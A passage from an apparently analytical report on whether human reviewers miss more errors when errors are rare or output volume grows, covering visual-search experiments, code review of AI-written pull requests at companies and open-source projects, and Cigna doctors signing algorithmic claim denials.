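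The evidence for this effect comes mostly from experiments in which people search images. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among other objects. A follow-up used X-ray images of luggage. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), 20 young adults looked for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds, and half of them could correct their previous answer by pressing a key.

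In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload of a 14-radiologist practice. They spread these over nine months so that only about 1% of all cases showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half of the cases showed cancer.

| Experiment | Missed when half the images had a target | Missed at 10% | Missed at 1–2% |
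|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues, tools | 7% | 16% | 30% |
| Follow-up, luggage X-rays | 20% | not tested | 46% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Evans and colleagues, mammograms | 12% | not tested | 30% |

People missed a larger share of targets as targets became rarer, but Lijo's model predicts a much steeper rise. When targets become 50 times rarer, a reviewer who follows the formula has a miss rate 50 times higher, or stops checking altogether. In the first experiment, the miss rate rose about fourfold, and the share of all images with a missed target fell from 3.5% to 0.3%. So these miss rates alone don't show that people relaxed too much.

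The better evidence against the model concerns how people miss rare targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading theory in which a searcher sets two thresholds. One is how long she looks before giving up, which is the only choice in Lijo's model. The other is how much evidence she needs before calling something a target. When targets are rare, she gives up sooner and demands more evidence, so she may look straight at a target and dismiss it.

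Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't consistently change. Slowing people down doesn't seem to solve the problem. In an experiment that Fleck and Mitroff describe, people penalized for answering too fast still missed many rare targets. In *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, Schneier (2010) quotes a study of the reverse case, where 98% of the bags contained a target. People raised more false alarms but didn't answer any faster.

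Demanding more evidence of a problem can be sensible when the problem is rare. Suppose a shadow is ten times as likely to appear on a scan with cancer as on one without. A patient with that shadow has a 91% chance of having cancer if half of all patients have it, but only a 9% chance if 1% do. Evans and colleagues consider this response to rarity "probably adaptive" in most circumstances but doubt that it suits cancer screening, where a miss can be so harmful. Similarly, a physician who notices an odd dose in a draft from a very reliable system has some reason to suspect her own memory, but she should still look up the dose if that takes ten seconds.

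Other causes of missed targets are harder to defend than a calculated saving of effort. Fleck and Mitroff found that many misses were slips of the hand, in which people saw the target but had already pressed the key for "no target". Letting them correct themselves removed most of the increase in misses when targets were rare. Such slips should matter more for someone clicking through a queue than for someone who spends ten minutes on a contract. A later experiment by Van Wert and colleagues found that people still often missed some types of rare target when they could make corrections. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to drifting attention.

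The frequency of each kind of error may matter as well as the overall error rate. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, analysed millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport security. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the targets that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. If the pattern extends to documents, a reviewer who corrects small mistakes every day could still miss a dangerous one that appears once a year.

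### Whether the effect holds for professionals

The mammogram study is the strongest evidence that professionals are affected in their real work. All six radiologists in the laboratory session found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed, so those seven weren't too faint to see. But the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the frequency of cancer. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. However, they didn't compare reading times, so interruptions or a heavier workload could explain part of the gap.

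Airport screeners seem to respond similarly. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) gave screeners several sets of bags, one of which contained many more banned objects than the others. The screeners were better at spotting the objects in that set, and the improvement carried over to the next one (Hopkin, *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*).

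Several studies of radiologists, however, found no such effect. In a laboratory experiment with 14 readers, Gur and colleagues found that the frequency of disease had no significant effect on accuracy. They measured accuracy by how well readers could tell diseased cases from healthy ones, an ability that rarity doesn't seem to change in other experiments either. Their re-analysis of the data, *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment* (2007), found that readers' confidence ratings did change with prevalence. Evans and colleagues consider this consistent with a change in how much evidence the readers demanded.

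In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, 22 experienced radiologists read the same 30 chest X-rays twice, after hearing different figures for how many were abnormal. Their accuracy didn't change significantly, but the lowest figure they heard was 9 in 30, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when disease is rare. Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013) found in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* that neither radiologists nor novices missed rarer lesions more often, and suggested that their task may have been too easy. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016), radiologists who expected more disease raised more false alarms in some cases but showed no other significant change.

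Across the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, professionals and novices didn't differ significantly in how they responded to rarity. The effect of rarity was larger when people learned after every answer whether they were right, so experiments with that feedback may overstate the effect in jobs where people seldom find out. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which could mean that some weak results went unpublished, though Caruso and colleagues think differences between the studies are a more likely explanation.

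All of these experiments used images. Finding an error in a well-written paragraph is a different task, because a reader has to understand a claim before she can doubt it. To measure the effect in AI drafts directly, researchers would have to plant errors about as rarely as a good system makes them. If one draft in a hundred contained an error, each reviewer would have to read 2,000 drafts to see only 20 errors.

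## Code review at a company that doubled its output with AI

Software companies have people review thousands of drafts every month and record each approval, a scale few researchers could match in an experiment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, published in July 2026 and later revised) uses such records to track code review at one company while AI took over most of the coding. The records show what reviewers did as the volume of work grew, but they can't be used to calculate a miss rate because nobody planted errors.

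The company is mid-sized and sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months. Productivity meant the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer merged into the shared code per month. The company did not limit the use of AI coding tools. It gave the researchers records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, but took no part in the analysis.

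Developers eventually doubled their output. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 lines, so developers don't seem to have raised the count by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

### Twice as much work for each reviewer

The number of developers grew too, so the company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. The load per reviewer therefore grew by a factor of

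3.1 / 1.5 ≈ 2.

This counts pull requests, so it doesn't include the extra reading in each one. *What are code reviews even for*, from DX, a firm that sells analytics to software companies, reports a similar increase of 64% in median pull request size.

The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Silent approvals stayed at about half of all pull requests. The share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%.

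These percentages are shares of a total that grew substantially, so they don't show that reviewers did less. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company handled about 310 in April 2026. The table applies the reported shares to those totals. The counts are approximate because the shares are rounded and may not all start from the same months.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
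| Written human comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| No human review | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |

Reviewers as a group commented on more pull requests than before, roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers. But almost nine in ten of the additional pull requests got either a silent approval or no human review. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

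The 99 pull requests that no human reviewed are not cases of rubber-stamping by a reviewer. Some skipped human review under company policy, because late in the period the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. The published figures don't include which changes this process approved or how often they were wrong, so they can't be used to judge whether the policy was wise.

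Silent approvals are harder to judge. Half of all pull requests were already approved silently before AI wrote much of the code, and a reviewer may have less to write if an AI reviewer has already pointed out the small problems. But a reviewer whose silent approvals double while their written reviews stay at three a month may have run out of time to read the code.

### What reviewers say about their own thoroughness

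A survey at another company offers some support for both readings. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company and survey responses from 2,590 others. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft. Among those asked, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. Some interviewees said this was possible because AI now handled the minor issues.

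However, 35% said that at least half the time they had reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. Of those who could compare, 47% said this happened more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 19% said less often. Among developers, 42% felt more pressure to review quickly and 13% felt less. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp" pull requests.

Most respondents thought using AI to review code had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%), but those who used it found it no easier to keep up with the volume. Newman and colleagues suggest that a heavy load may lead people to adopt AI review, which would hide some of its benefit.

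The survey probably missed the least engaged reviewers. The researchers invited only people who had posted a comment in the company's code system in the previous six weeks, which excluded anyone who had approved everything without commenting. Only about 9% of those invited gave usable answers. People may also misjudge their own thoroughness, like the physicians who approved faulty messages and then called the drafts safe.

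The survey also casts doubt on written comments as a measure of human attention. Of the respondents who described how they use AI for review, 46% had it generate comments and then chose which to post, and 13% posted its comments by hand without changing them. He and colleagues excluded comments from bot accounts and comments that matched the templates of automated tools. If reviewers at their company also posted AI-written comments under their own names, some could still have been counted as human, and the 21% of pull requests with a written human comment would then overstate how many a person had examined closely.

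### Comparing AI-labelled changes with others

If reviewers approve AI-written code without proper scrutiny because they trust the AI, they should give it less attention than code written by people. He and colleagues tested this by comparing pull requests that the company labels as AI-authored with unlabelled ones by the same author in the same month, since a trusted senior engineer may get quick approvals whatever tools she uses. They also adjusted for the number of lines and files, because AI-authored changes were longer.

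After the June 2025 announcement, AI-labelled pull requests were about as likely as others to get a human review (an estimated difference of 0.2 percentage points). They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to be merged or closed after the first human review. They went through about the same number of review rounds, so the delay doesn't seem to come from authors redoing their work more often. He and colleagues take the extra comments as a sign that reviewers engaged more with AI-labelled changes.

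This is good evidence that reviewers were not more lenient with AI code than with other code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar result for public repositories, where a gap in review rates between AI and other pull requests disappeared after weighting by contributor.

But the comparison can't detect a loss of scrutiny that affects all code equally. If reviewers started to skim everything, the difference between labelled and unlabelled changes would stay at zero. By the end of the period, about 90% of pull requests carried the label, so reviewers could review AI code as carefully as other code and still read far less of the total. Separating a general loss of scrutiny from one specific to AI code will matter for judging how much of the loss comes from trust in AI.

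The extra comments and time are also weaker evidence of careful reading than they appear. The 9% increase in comments comes from a formula that adds one to each comment count, so a pull request that would otherwise have had one comment gets about 0.17 more. The 20% increase is in elapsed time, which includes hours when nobody is reading the change, such as when it waits overnight for a second look.

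The company's overall delays suggest that waiting was a large part of it. He and colleagues measured the time from first commit to merge that only the slowest tenth of pull requests exceeded. For all pull requests, this peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For those with a written human comment, it peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, above the roughly 63 hours before volume took off. The company thus sped up by sending a smaller share of its code through substantive human review.

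### What the AI label might hide

The researchers did not control the label or know exactly how the company applied it. Of 113 developers with no recorded use of the two main AI coding tools, 36 had at least one labelled pull request, though they may have used other tools. Some unlabelled pull requests may also contain AI-written code, which would make labelled and unlabelled pull requests look more alike than they are.

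Developers also choose which changes to make with AI. If they choose safe, routine ones, a careful reviewer could reasonably spend less time on them, so equal attention would mean that reviewers were being unusually strict. If they choose changes that are more complicated than their length suggests, the extra comments may reflect that complexity. He and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

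AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely than unlabelled ones to be *reverts*, which are changes that undo an earlier one. This figure doesn't show how often AI code was itself undone. The difference also complicates the comparison of comments and delays. Undoing a recent change usually needs little discussion, so the larger share of reverts among unlabelled pull requests could make their reviews seem to take less time and discussion.

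Raw comparisons can mislead even more. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, cites figures from the analytics firm LinearB showing that AI-generated pull requests waited 4.6 times as long as unassisted ones for a reviewer to pick them up. When He and colleagues controlled for author and month, the wait was only about 15% longer. The figures come from different companies, but some of the gap between them is probably due to who submits AI code and how large the changes are.

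### Why stable merge and revert rates don't settle the matter

The loss of human review didn't lead to an obvious rise in bad code, which is the study's most reassuring result. The merge rate was essentially flat, according to He and colleagues, and reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. At the level of AI use reached by April 2026, developers produced about 1.8 times as many pull requests as they would have without AI, but only 1.4 times as many reverts.

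The merge rate is the weaker of these two measures because it depends on the review process in question. If reviewers approved everything unread, the merge rate would be high and very stable. It gradually fell from 91% to 85%, which is evidence against universal approval. But AI also means that less effort is lost when an attempt fails, so authors may have abandoned more of their own changes without any reviewer objecting.

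Reverts are better evidence, since developers would probably have had to undo many changes if a large number had been broken. But output was highest in the final months, so there was little time to notice faults in the newest code. Gradual declines in quality, such as code becoming harder to maintain, might never cause a revert.

Developers can also repair a faulty change with a later one. Bug fixes grew faster than any other kind of pull request, to about 2.6 times their previous level. That could mean AI-written code had more bugs, or that AI let developers fix old bugs they had never had time for. The researchers might have been able to tell which from the company's issue tracker, but they didn't have access to it.

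The researchers tried to separate the two explanations by checking what authors did in the week after merging a pull request. After an AI-labelled one, the same author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code base, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. The small difference between the two could easily be chance (p = 0.78). So authors who had used AI were busier in general afterwards, not especially with repairs.

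This check is sensible but imprecise. Authors opened a bug fix within a week of about 45% of all merged pull requests, so most of those fixes were probably unrelated to the earlier change. The check also misses faults that a colleague fixed or that took more than two weeks to find (the longest period the researchers tried).

The revert rate could also have stayed stable despite much worse checking if newer AI models made fewer serious mistakes, but nobody measured the error rate of the drafts. If the drafts did improve, the company may have been right to review less. If they didn't, the stable rate would suggest that the human reviews it gave up had caught few of the faults that lead to reverts, or that AI review caught them instead. He and colleagues conclude only that quality didn't suddenly drop. They say they can't rule out more defects, more incidents or code that is harder to maintain.

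### One unusually willing company

The study covers a young company with many new code repositories, generous budgets and managers who wanted AI to succeed, so He and colleagues regard the gain in output as closer to an upper bound than an average. The decline in review may not be an upper bound. A bank that requires a person to approve every change couldn't let a third of changes through without human approval, but its reviewers might respond to the same load with even more silent approvals.

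The study also had no comparison company. To estimate the effect on output, the researchers compared developers who adopted AI with colleagues who hadn't, but they could only describe how review changed across the whole organisation. New managers, different approval rules or a change in the kind of software being built could also have affected review. The timing makes AI the obvious main cause, since the strain on reviewers grew along with AI-authored code.

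### Records from other companies

Several large technology companies report the same pressure on reviewers, though in much less detail. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer rose 51% in a year and lines per change roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review. Slower reviews aren't necessarily worse, though, and the paper doesn't report how closely reviewers read the code.

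Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company's code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and that the share of its pull requests getting substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced its own AI reviewer. The 54% presumably includes the AI reviewer's comments, so it doesn't show that people read more. The AI reviewer raised issues in 31% of pull requests under 50 lines and 84% of those over 1,000 lines, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as wrong. This suggests that human reviewers had been leaving out some useful comments. But engineers may ignore a wrong finding without marking it, and Anthropic published these figures to launch the product.

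At Salesforce, code volume grew by about 30%, while the time people spent reviewing the largest pull requests levelled off or declined. In *Scaling Code Reviews*, Appajodu and Boyapati conclude that reviewers "were no longer meaningfully engaging with changes". This is plausible, since a larger change should normally take longer to check. But they don't publish the underlying data, and better tools or simpler changes could also have reduced the time. They were also explaining why Salesforce had built a new review system.

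Company figures on what happens after approval conflict. The Decoder's *Salesforce claims AI agents cut a 231-day migration to 13 days* reports that merged pull requests per developer at Salesforce rose 79% in the year to April 2026 while incidents fell 5%, but notes that nobody outside the company can verify its productivity figures. If both figures are right, Salesforce avoided an increase in incidents even though its own engineers had worried that reviewers were disengaging.

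Faros AI, another analytics firm, found much worse results in data covering 22,000 developers at many companies. In a post on the Faros report, Hyrax (2026) gives a 243% rise in incidents per pull request and a 31.3% rise in merges without any review. The report compares each organisation's period of lowest AI use with its period of highest use, so other changes between the two could have contributed. If the 31.3% refers to the number of unreviewed merges and not their share, total merges may have grown faster. These figures come from a vendor's summary and deserve less weight than He and colleagues' analysis, but they are a reason not to assume that stable reverts at one company are typical.

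The strongest evidence for leaving some changes to machines comes from Meta. Its RADAR system approves low-risk code changes without waiting for a human reviewer. It scores each change's risk of causing a failure in a live service, and a language model then reads those that score below a set threshold. RADAR approves a change only if the model finds nothing risky in it. At the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged about 331,000. The changes it reviewed had one-third the revert rate of other changes and one-fiftieth the rate of serious incidents.

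Adams and colleagues caution that this is not an estimate of RADAR's effect, because RADAR received the safest changes to begin with. The difference in risk can be large. At one setting of the risk score they describe, the riskiest 10% of changes contain 60% of those that cause incidents, so a change from that group is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as one from the other 90%, regardless of who reviews it. The rates also include about 200,000 changes that RADAR reviewed but didn't merge.

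Experts at Meta also examined the incidents that followed RADAR's reviews, and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. They already knew what had gone wrong when they made that judgement, and they didn't test it on actual reviewers. If they were right, requiring a person to approve those changes would have given reviewers more work without preventing any of the incidents.

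## Open-source code review and the length of what is submitted

At the company that doubled its output with AI, pull requests also grew longer, so reviewers needed to read more per change to keep to their old standard. The company's records don't show whether they did. Open-source projects publish their code, reviews and comments, so researchers can compare how much reviewers write with how much they were given to read.

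*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* analyses 2,135 public repositories (shared stores of code) from 224 organisations that develop AI. The paper mainly proposes a remedy in which auditors question developers about their own work. The data cover early 2024, before coding agents were common, and October 2025 to June 2026. A merged pull request counts as reviewed if someone other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks.

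Excluding the most prolific accounts, people reviewed 77% to 78% of merged pull requests in early 2024. In the later period, they reviewed 78% to 82% of merged pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for those with signs of AI use was lower in every month, by a median of 8.1 percentage points.

That comparison counts every pull request equally, so repositories with a huge output dominate it. When the researchers weighted each repository by its number of regular programmers, the gap disappeared, and both rates were 78% in June 2026. Most teams therefore seem to have reviewed the two kinds about equally often, while some repositories with a high output per programmer merged more AI changes without review.

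The result is less clear-cut for the 332 repositories active throughout. Even after weighting, reviewers there covered a smaller share of AI changes in eight of the nine months. The typical difference was about 3 points, but it had shrunk to about 1 point by spring 2026.

The 42 most prolific accounts, which each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, had much lower review rates. The researchers call them "fleet operators". People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. However, the researchers chose the accounts by volume alone and didn't check how much AI they used. Most of the fall also came from repositories that weren't active in every quarter. In repositories that were active throughout, the rate was about 49% in early 2024 and 44% in June 2026, after a dip to 29% in February.

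### What a search for AI use misses

The researchers looked for three signs of AI use. Some AI tools add a standard note to the record of a change, such as "Generated with Claude Code". Some agents submit changes from their own accounts. Others start the name of the working copy of the code with a prefix such as "codex/". These prefixes can mislead, since a person can choose the same one. The researchers could confirm an AI origin for 95% of the "codex/" changes they sampled but only 42% of the "claude/" ones. They identified few changes by an ambiguous name alone, so this hardly affects the totals.

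Missed AI use is a bigger problem. A developer who accepts AI suggestions in her editor, or submits AI-written code under her own name, may leave no trace of the AI's involvement. OpenAI's Codex CLI, a popular tool, adds no note of its use by default. Some projects combine all the commits in a change into one when they merge it, which can erase any such notes.

The 17% of pull requests with traces of AI in spring 2026 is therefore a minimum for AI use. Regular contributors with no traces of AI submitted 2.3 times as much code as in early 2024, compared with 3 times for those with traces. Some contributors without traces were probably using AI too, which would make the comparison less clear, as unlabelled AI code may have done at the company.

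### Comments per change and comments per line

Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines fell by more than half. The figure includes only comments attached to particular lines in pull requests that a person reviewed, so unreviewed changes can't explain the fall.

The figure can drop because reviewers write fewer comments or because changes get longer. The published monthly totals make it possible to separate the two.

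| | Lines per pull request | Comments per pull request | Comments per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI traces, early 2024 | 366 | 1.45 | 3.96 |
| No AI traces, June 2026 | 603 | 1.10 | 1.82 |
| AI traces, June 2026 | 772 | 1.11 | 1.44 |

In June 2026, pull requests with AI traces were 28% longer on average than the others but received the same number of comments, so they had fewer comments per line only because they were longer. Comments per line have fallen since early 2024 both because pull requests without AI traces became 65% longer and because reviewers wrote about a quarter fewer comments on each.

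An invented example shows why it matters whether a reviewer's effort depends on the number of changes or the number of lines. Leila reviews 12 changes a day, each 100 lines long, and spends ten minutes on each. Then her colleagues start using AI and send her 24 changes a day, each 200 lines long. She can respond in several ways.

| | Time per change | Time per line | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
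| Before AI | 10 minutes | 6 seconds | 2 hours |
| Same time per line | 20 minutes | 6 seconds | 8 hours |
| Same time per change | 10 minutes | 3 seconds | 4 hours |
| Same total time | 5 minutes | 1.5 seconds | 2 hours |

If changes double in both number and length and Leila still spends ten minutes on each, her manager will see that her total review time has doubled and her time per change has not fallen. But she will be spending half as much time on each line.

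Whether she should spend the same time per line depends on what the extra lines contain. In the model of worthwhile checking described earlier, a reviewer should spend 12.3 minutes on a draft with a 10% chance of an error that takes five minutes to find on average. If doubling the draft's length doubles both the chance of an error and the average time needed to find it, the best checking time also doubles, to 24.7 minutes, so the time per line stays the same. If the extra lines take time to search but add no risk of error, the best checking time is only about 18 minutes.

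Some of the extra lines in the open-source data may not need reading, because the line counts include automatically generated files. A few enormous pull requests can also raise the average a lot. More generated files would reduce comments per line without any loss of scrutiny, but they wouldn't explain why human reviewers also wrote fewer comments per pull request. That might have happened because AI reviewers raised the obvious points first.

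Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 15% of the changes that resulted from code review affected how the program worked. Most of the others concerned its structure or documentation. Reviewers who write fewer comments may therefore be leaving out mostly comments about structure and documentation.

Length may affect review time more than it affects comments. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied projects on GitHub, the largest site for open-source code, after it introduced an AI reviewer in February 2025. Pull requests from people became shorter and went through review faster, while those from automated accounts became longer and took longer to merge. This is consistent with longer changes needing more review, but the two groups differed in other ways. Most of the automated accounts were simple programs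 for routine updates, not AI agents. The time before a merge also includes waiting as well as review.

### Merging without a review

A pull request closes when somebody merges it into the project, rejects it or withdraws it. Review is a separate step that many projects don't enforce, so an author with the right permissions can often merge a change that nobody else has looked at.

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests that people made with and without AI agents, in the same repositories over the same period. Among merged pull requests, 79% of those made with AI were merged without a comment or review from any person other than the author, compared with 20% of those made without it. Among pull requests that closed unmerged, the figures were 60% with AI and 26% without.

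They also grouped submitters by how much of the project's existing code each had written. In the table, core members are the half of existing contributors who had written the most, and newcomers had written none.

| Author | Merged with no feedback from another person | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|
| Core member with AI | 61% | 25 hours |
| Newcomer with AI | 87% | 4 hours |
| Core member without AI | 15% | 56 hours |
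| Newcomer without AI | 23% | 88 hours |

(The paper's abstract gives about 80% for newcomers with AI, but that is the figure for all authors who used AI.)

It would be alarming if projects merged AI code from strangers within hours and without comment. Gao and colleagues suggest that these contributors may have chosen easy tasks, but didn't analyse the content of the changes or compare changes of the same length. If the changes were mostly one-line fixes, a maintainer could have checked them in seconds and merged them without comment.

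Many of the newcomers may not have been outsiders, either. The researchers determined who had written the existing code just before the project's first AI-assisted pull request, so an employee who joined the next week would count as a newcomer, as would a founder with a second account. Outsiders usually can't merge their own changes, so such fast merges without feedback suggest that many of these authors had permission to merge. If they merged their own code, those merges aren't evidence that reviewers rubber-stamp AI-assisted work.

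The result was almost the opposite for pull requests from an AI agent's own account, of which only 1.3% closed without any human feedback. But that feedback may come from the person who gave the agent the task. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that agents' pull requests in their GitHub data had either more or less independent review than human ones, depending on whether they counted that person as a reviewer or as the author.

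### Whether reviewers relax over time

In the same GitHub data, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human pull requests. Developers may have merged agents' work unchecked at first and then become more careful.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the share that ended in approval rose from 30% to 37%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on particular lines as they gained experience, from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79. The median length of the pull requests barely changed, so longer submissions don't explain the drop in comments.

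Both trends can be real, since reviewers may be looking at more of the agents' pull requests and writing less about each.

Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. This is weak evidence, because a reviewer who approves a change usually has less to criticise. If the agents had improved, reviewers would have approved more and commented less even while reading just as carefully. The researchers acknowledge having no measure of code quality.

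A better argument against general leniency is that, in the same repositories, the approval rate for human-written pull requests fell from 38% in January 2025 to 29% in June, while the rate for agents' work rose. Something about the agents' work, or how reviewers saw it, must have changed.

Reviewers' median response time also rose, from 3.9 hours in their earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones. Yu and colleagues attribute this mostly to longer queues. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of discussion over AI-generated code than over human-written code, another sign of continued engagement. The extra rounds could mean closer scrutiny, or just more faults to discuss.

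### The reasons reviewers give

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues also collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads. From those about code review, they drew a random sample of 3,100 and used a language model to sort the claims in it. These texts contain the reasons that people in the field give for checking less. They can't show how common a behaviour is, because their writers tend to be enthusiasts, critics or companies with something to sell, and AI may have written some of the texts.

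Complaints most often start with volume. One writer said that engineers with 200 AI-generated pull requests to review are "skimming, not reading". Others describe fatigue, and some say a few hours of reading AI code drains them more than a much longer spell of writing their own. Both complaints describe the workload effect.

Two other reasons are more specific to AI drafts. First, AI code looks professional even when it is wrong, and as one writer puts it, "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Second, a reviewer can ask a colleague what a strange line is for, but a colleague who had an AI write it may not know. If the reviewer can't find out what the code is meant to do, she can't easily judge whether it does it, however long she looks.

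Some reviewers instead read AI code more sceptically. One compared it to the work of an overconfident junior developer and reported reading "every line like it's a puzzle". Agarwal and colleagues suggest that such scepticism can offset the effect of polish but slows reviews. They present all of these links as hypotheses to test.

### Planted bugs in long and short changes

Planted bugs could show whether reviewers miss more in longer changes, but most of the experiments so far have used short pieces of code.

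*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) reports an experiment that came close to testing length. Twenty-eight developers, some of them graduate students, reviewed either large changes or changes split into smaller, coherent parts. Those who reviewed the smaller parts raised fewer false alarms but found no more real defects. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Splitting a change also doesn't reduce the amount of code to read. In Leila's case, it would turn 24 long changes into 48 short ones, and she would still have four times as many lines to read as before.

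*First Come First Served* (2022) describes an experiment on whether reviewers overlook bugs because of where a file appears in a change. The researchers planted two unrelated bugs in a change of five files and kept the two faulty files about the same length, at 46 and 44 lines. They expected position to matter more in a larger change, but they also expected more participants to give up before finishing one. Experiments on length generally face this problem, because volunteers are least likely to finish the long reviews that matter most to the question. The files in Khojah and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment averaged only 77 lines, and participants had up to ten minutes for each. The average pull request in the AI research repositories was about eight to ten times as long.

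Records of real projects cover longer changes but can't isolate the effect of length. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) summarises research in which bugs were more likely to get through when reviewers had longer queues, less reviewing experience or less familiarity with the project. Long queues may cause hasty reviews, but a project rushing to meet a deadline could have both long queues and badly written code.

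Experiments with planted bugs in AI-written code are rarer still. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a programming course in which researchers inserted small, realistic bugs into AI-generated code. They analysed 2,636 student sessions, including 6,071 occasions when a student responded to buggy code. The bugs came with the kind of feedback developers get when they test a program. The exercise is therefore useful for teaching students to repair AI code, but a student who has seen a failed test already knows that something is wrong, whereas a reviewer reading a plausible pull request has to suspect the error first.

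The closest evidence on professionals is the experiment by Singh and colleagues described earlier, in which people accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Complexity isn't the same as length, since even a short function can be intricate. To test the effect of length, researchers could plant the same bug in a 60-line and a 600-line AI-written change of similar difficulty, and let professionals take as long as they liked. Review times and miss rates would show whether reviewers put more effort into the longer change, and whether that was enough to catch the bug as often as in the shorter one.

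## Insurance doctors who signed algorithmic denials in seconds

Internal records from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, come closer to showing how long reviewers spent reading than code review records, which count comments and measure the hours before a merge. In March 2023, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that company doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputes the average, and no court has yet tested it.

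Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares the codes on a medical bill with a list. It is not a language model, but a licensed professional had to sign the decisions it prepared, just as an accountable reviewer signs off on an AI draft.

### From a bill to a signed denial

After a patient has a test or treatment, the doctor who provided it bills Cigna with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis. The software checks whether the diagnosis is on the list of conditions for which Cigna considers that procedure medically necessary. For a vitamin D test, the list has more than 200 diagnosis codes, according to Cigna's statement *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

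Accounts of the next step differ. Former employees told ProPublica that medical directors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to "click and submit" 50 at a time. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides of a lawsuit filed, Cigna's lawyers state that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, but the lawyers don't mention the patient's medical record in that list.

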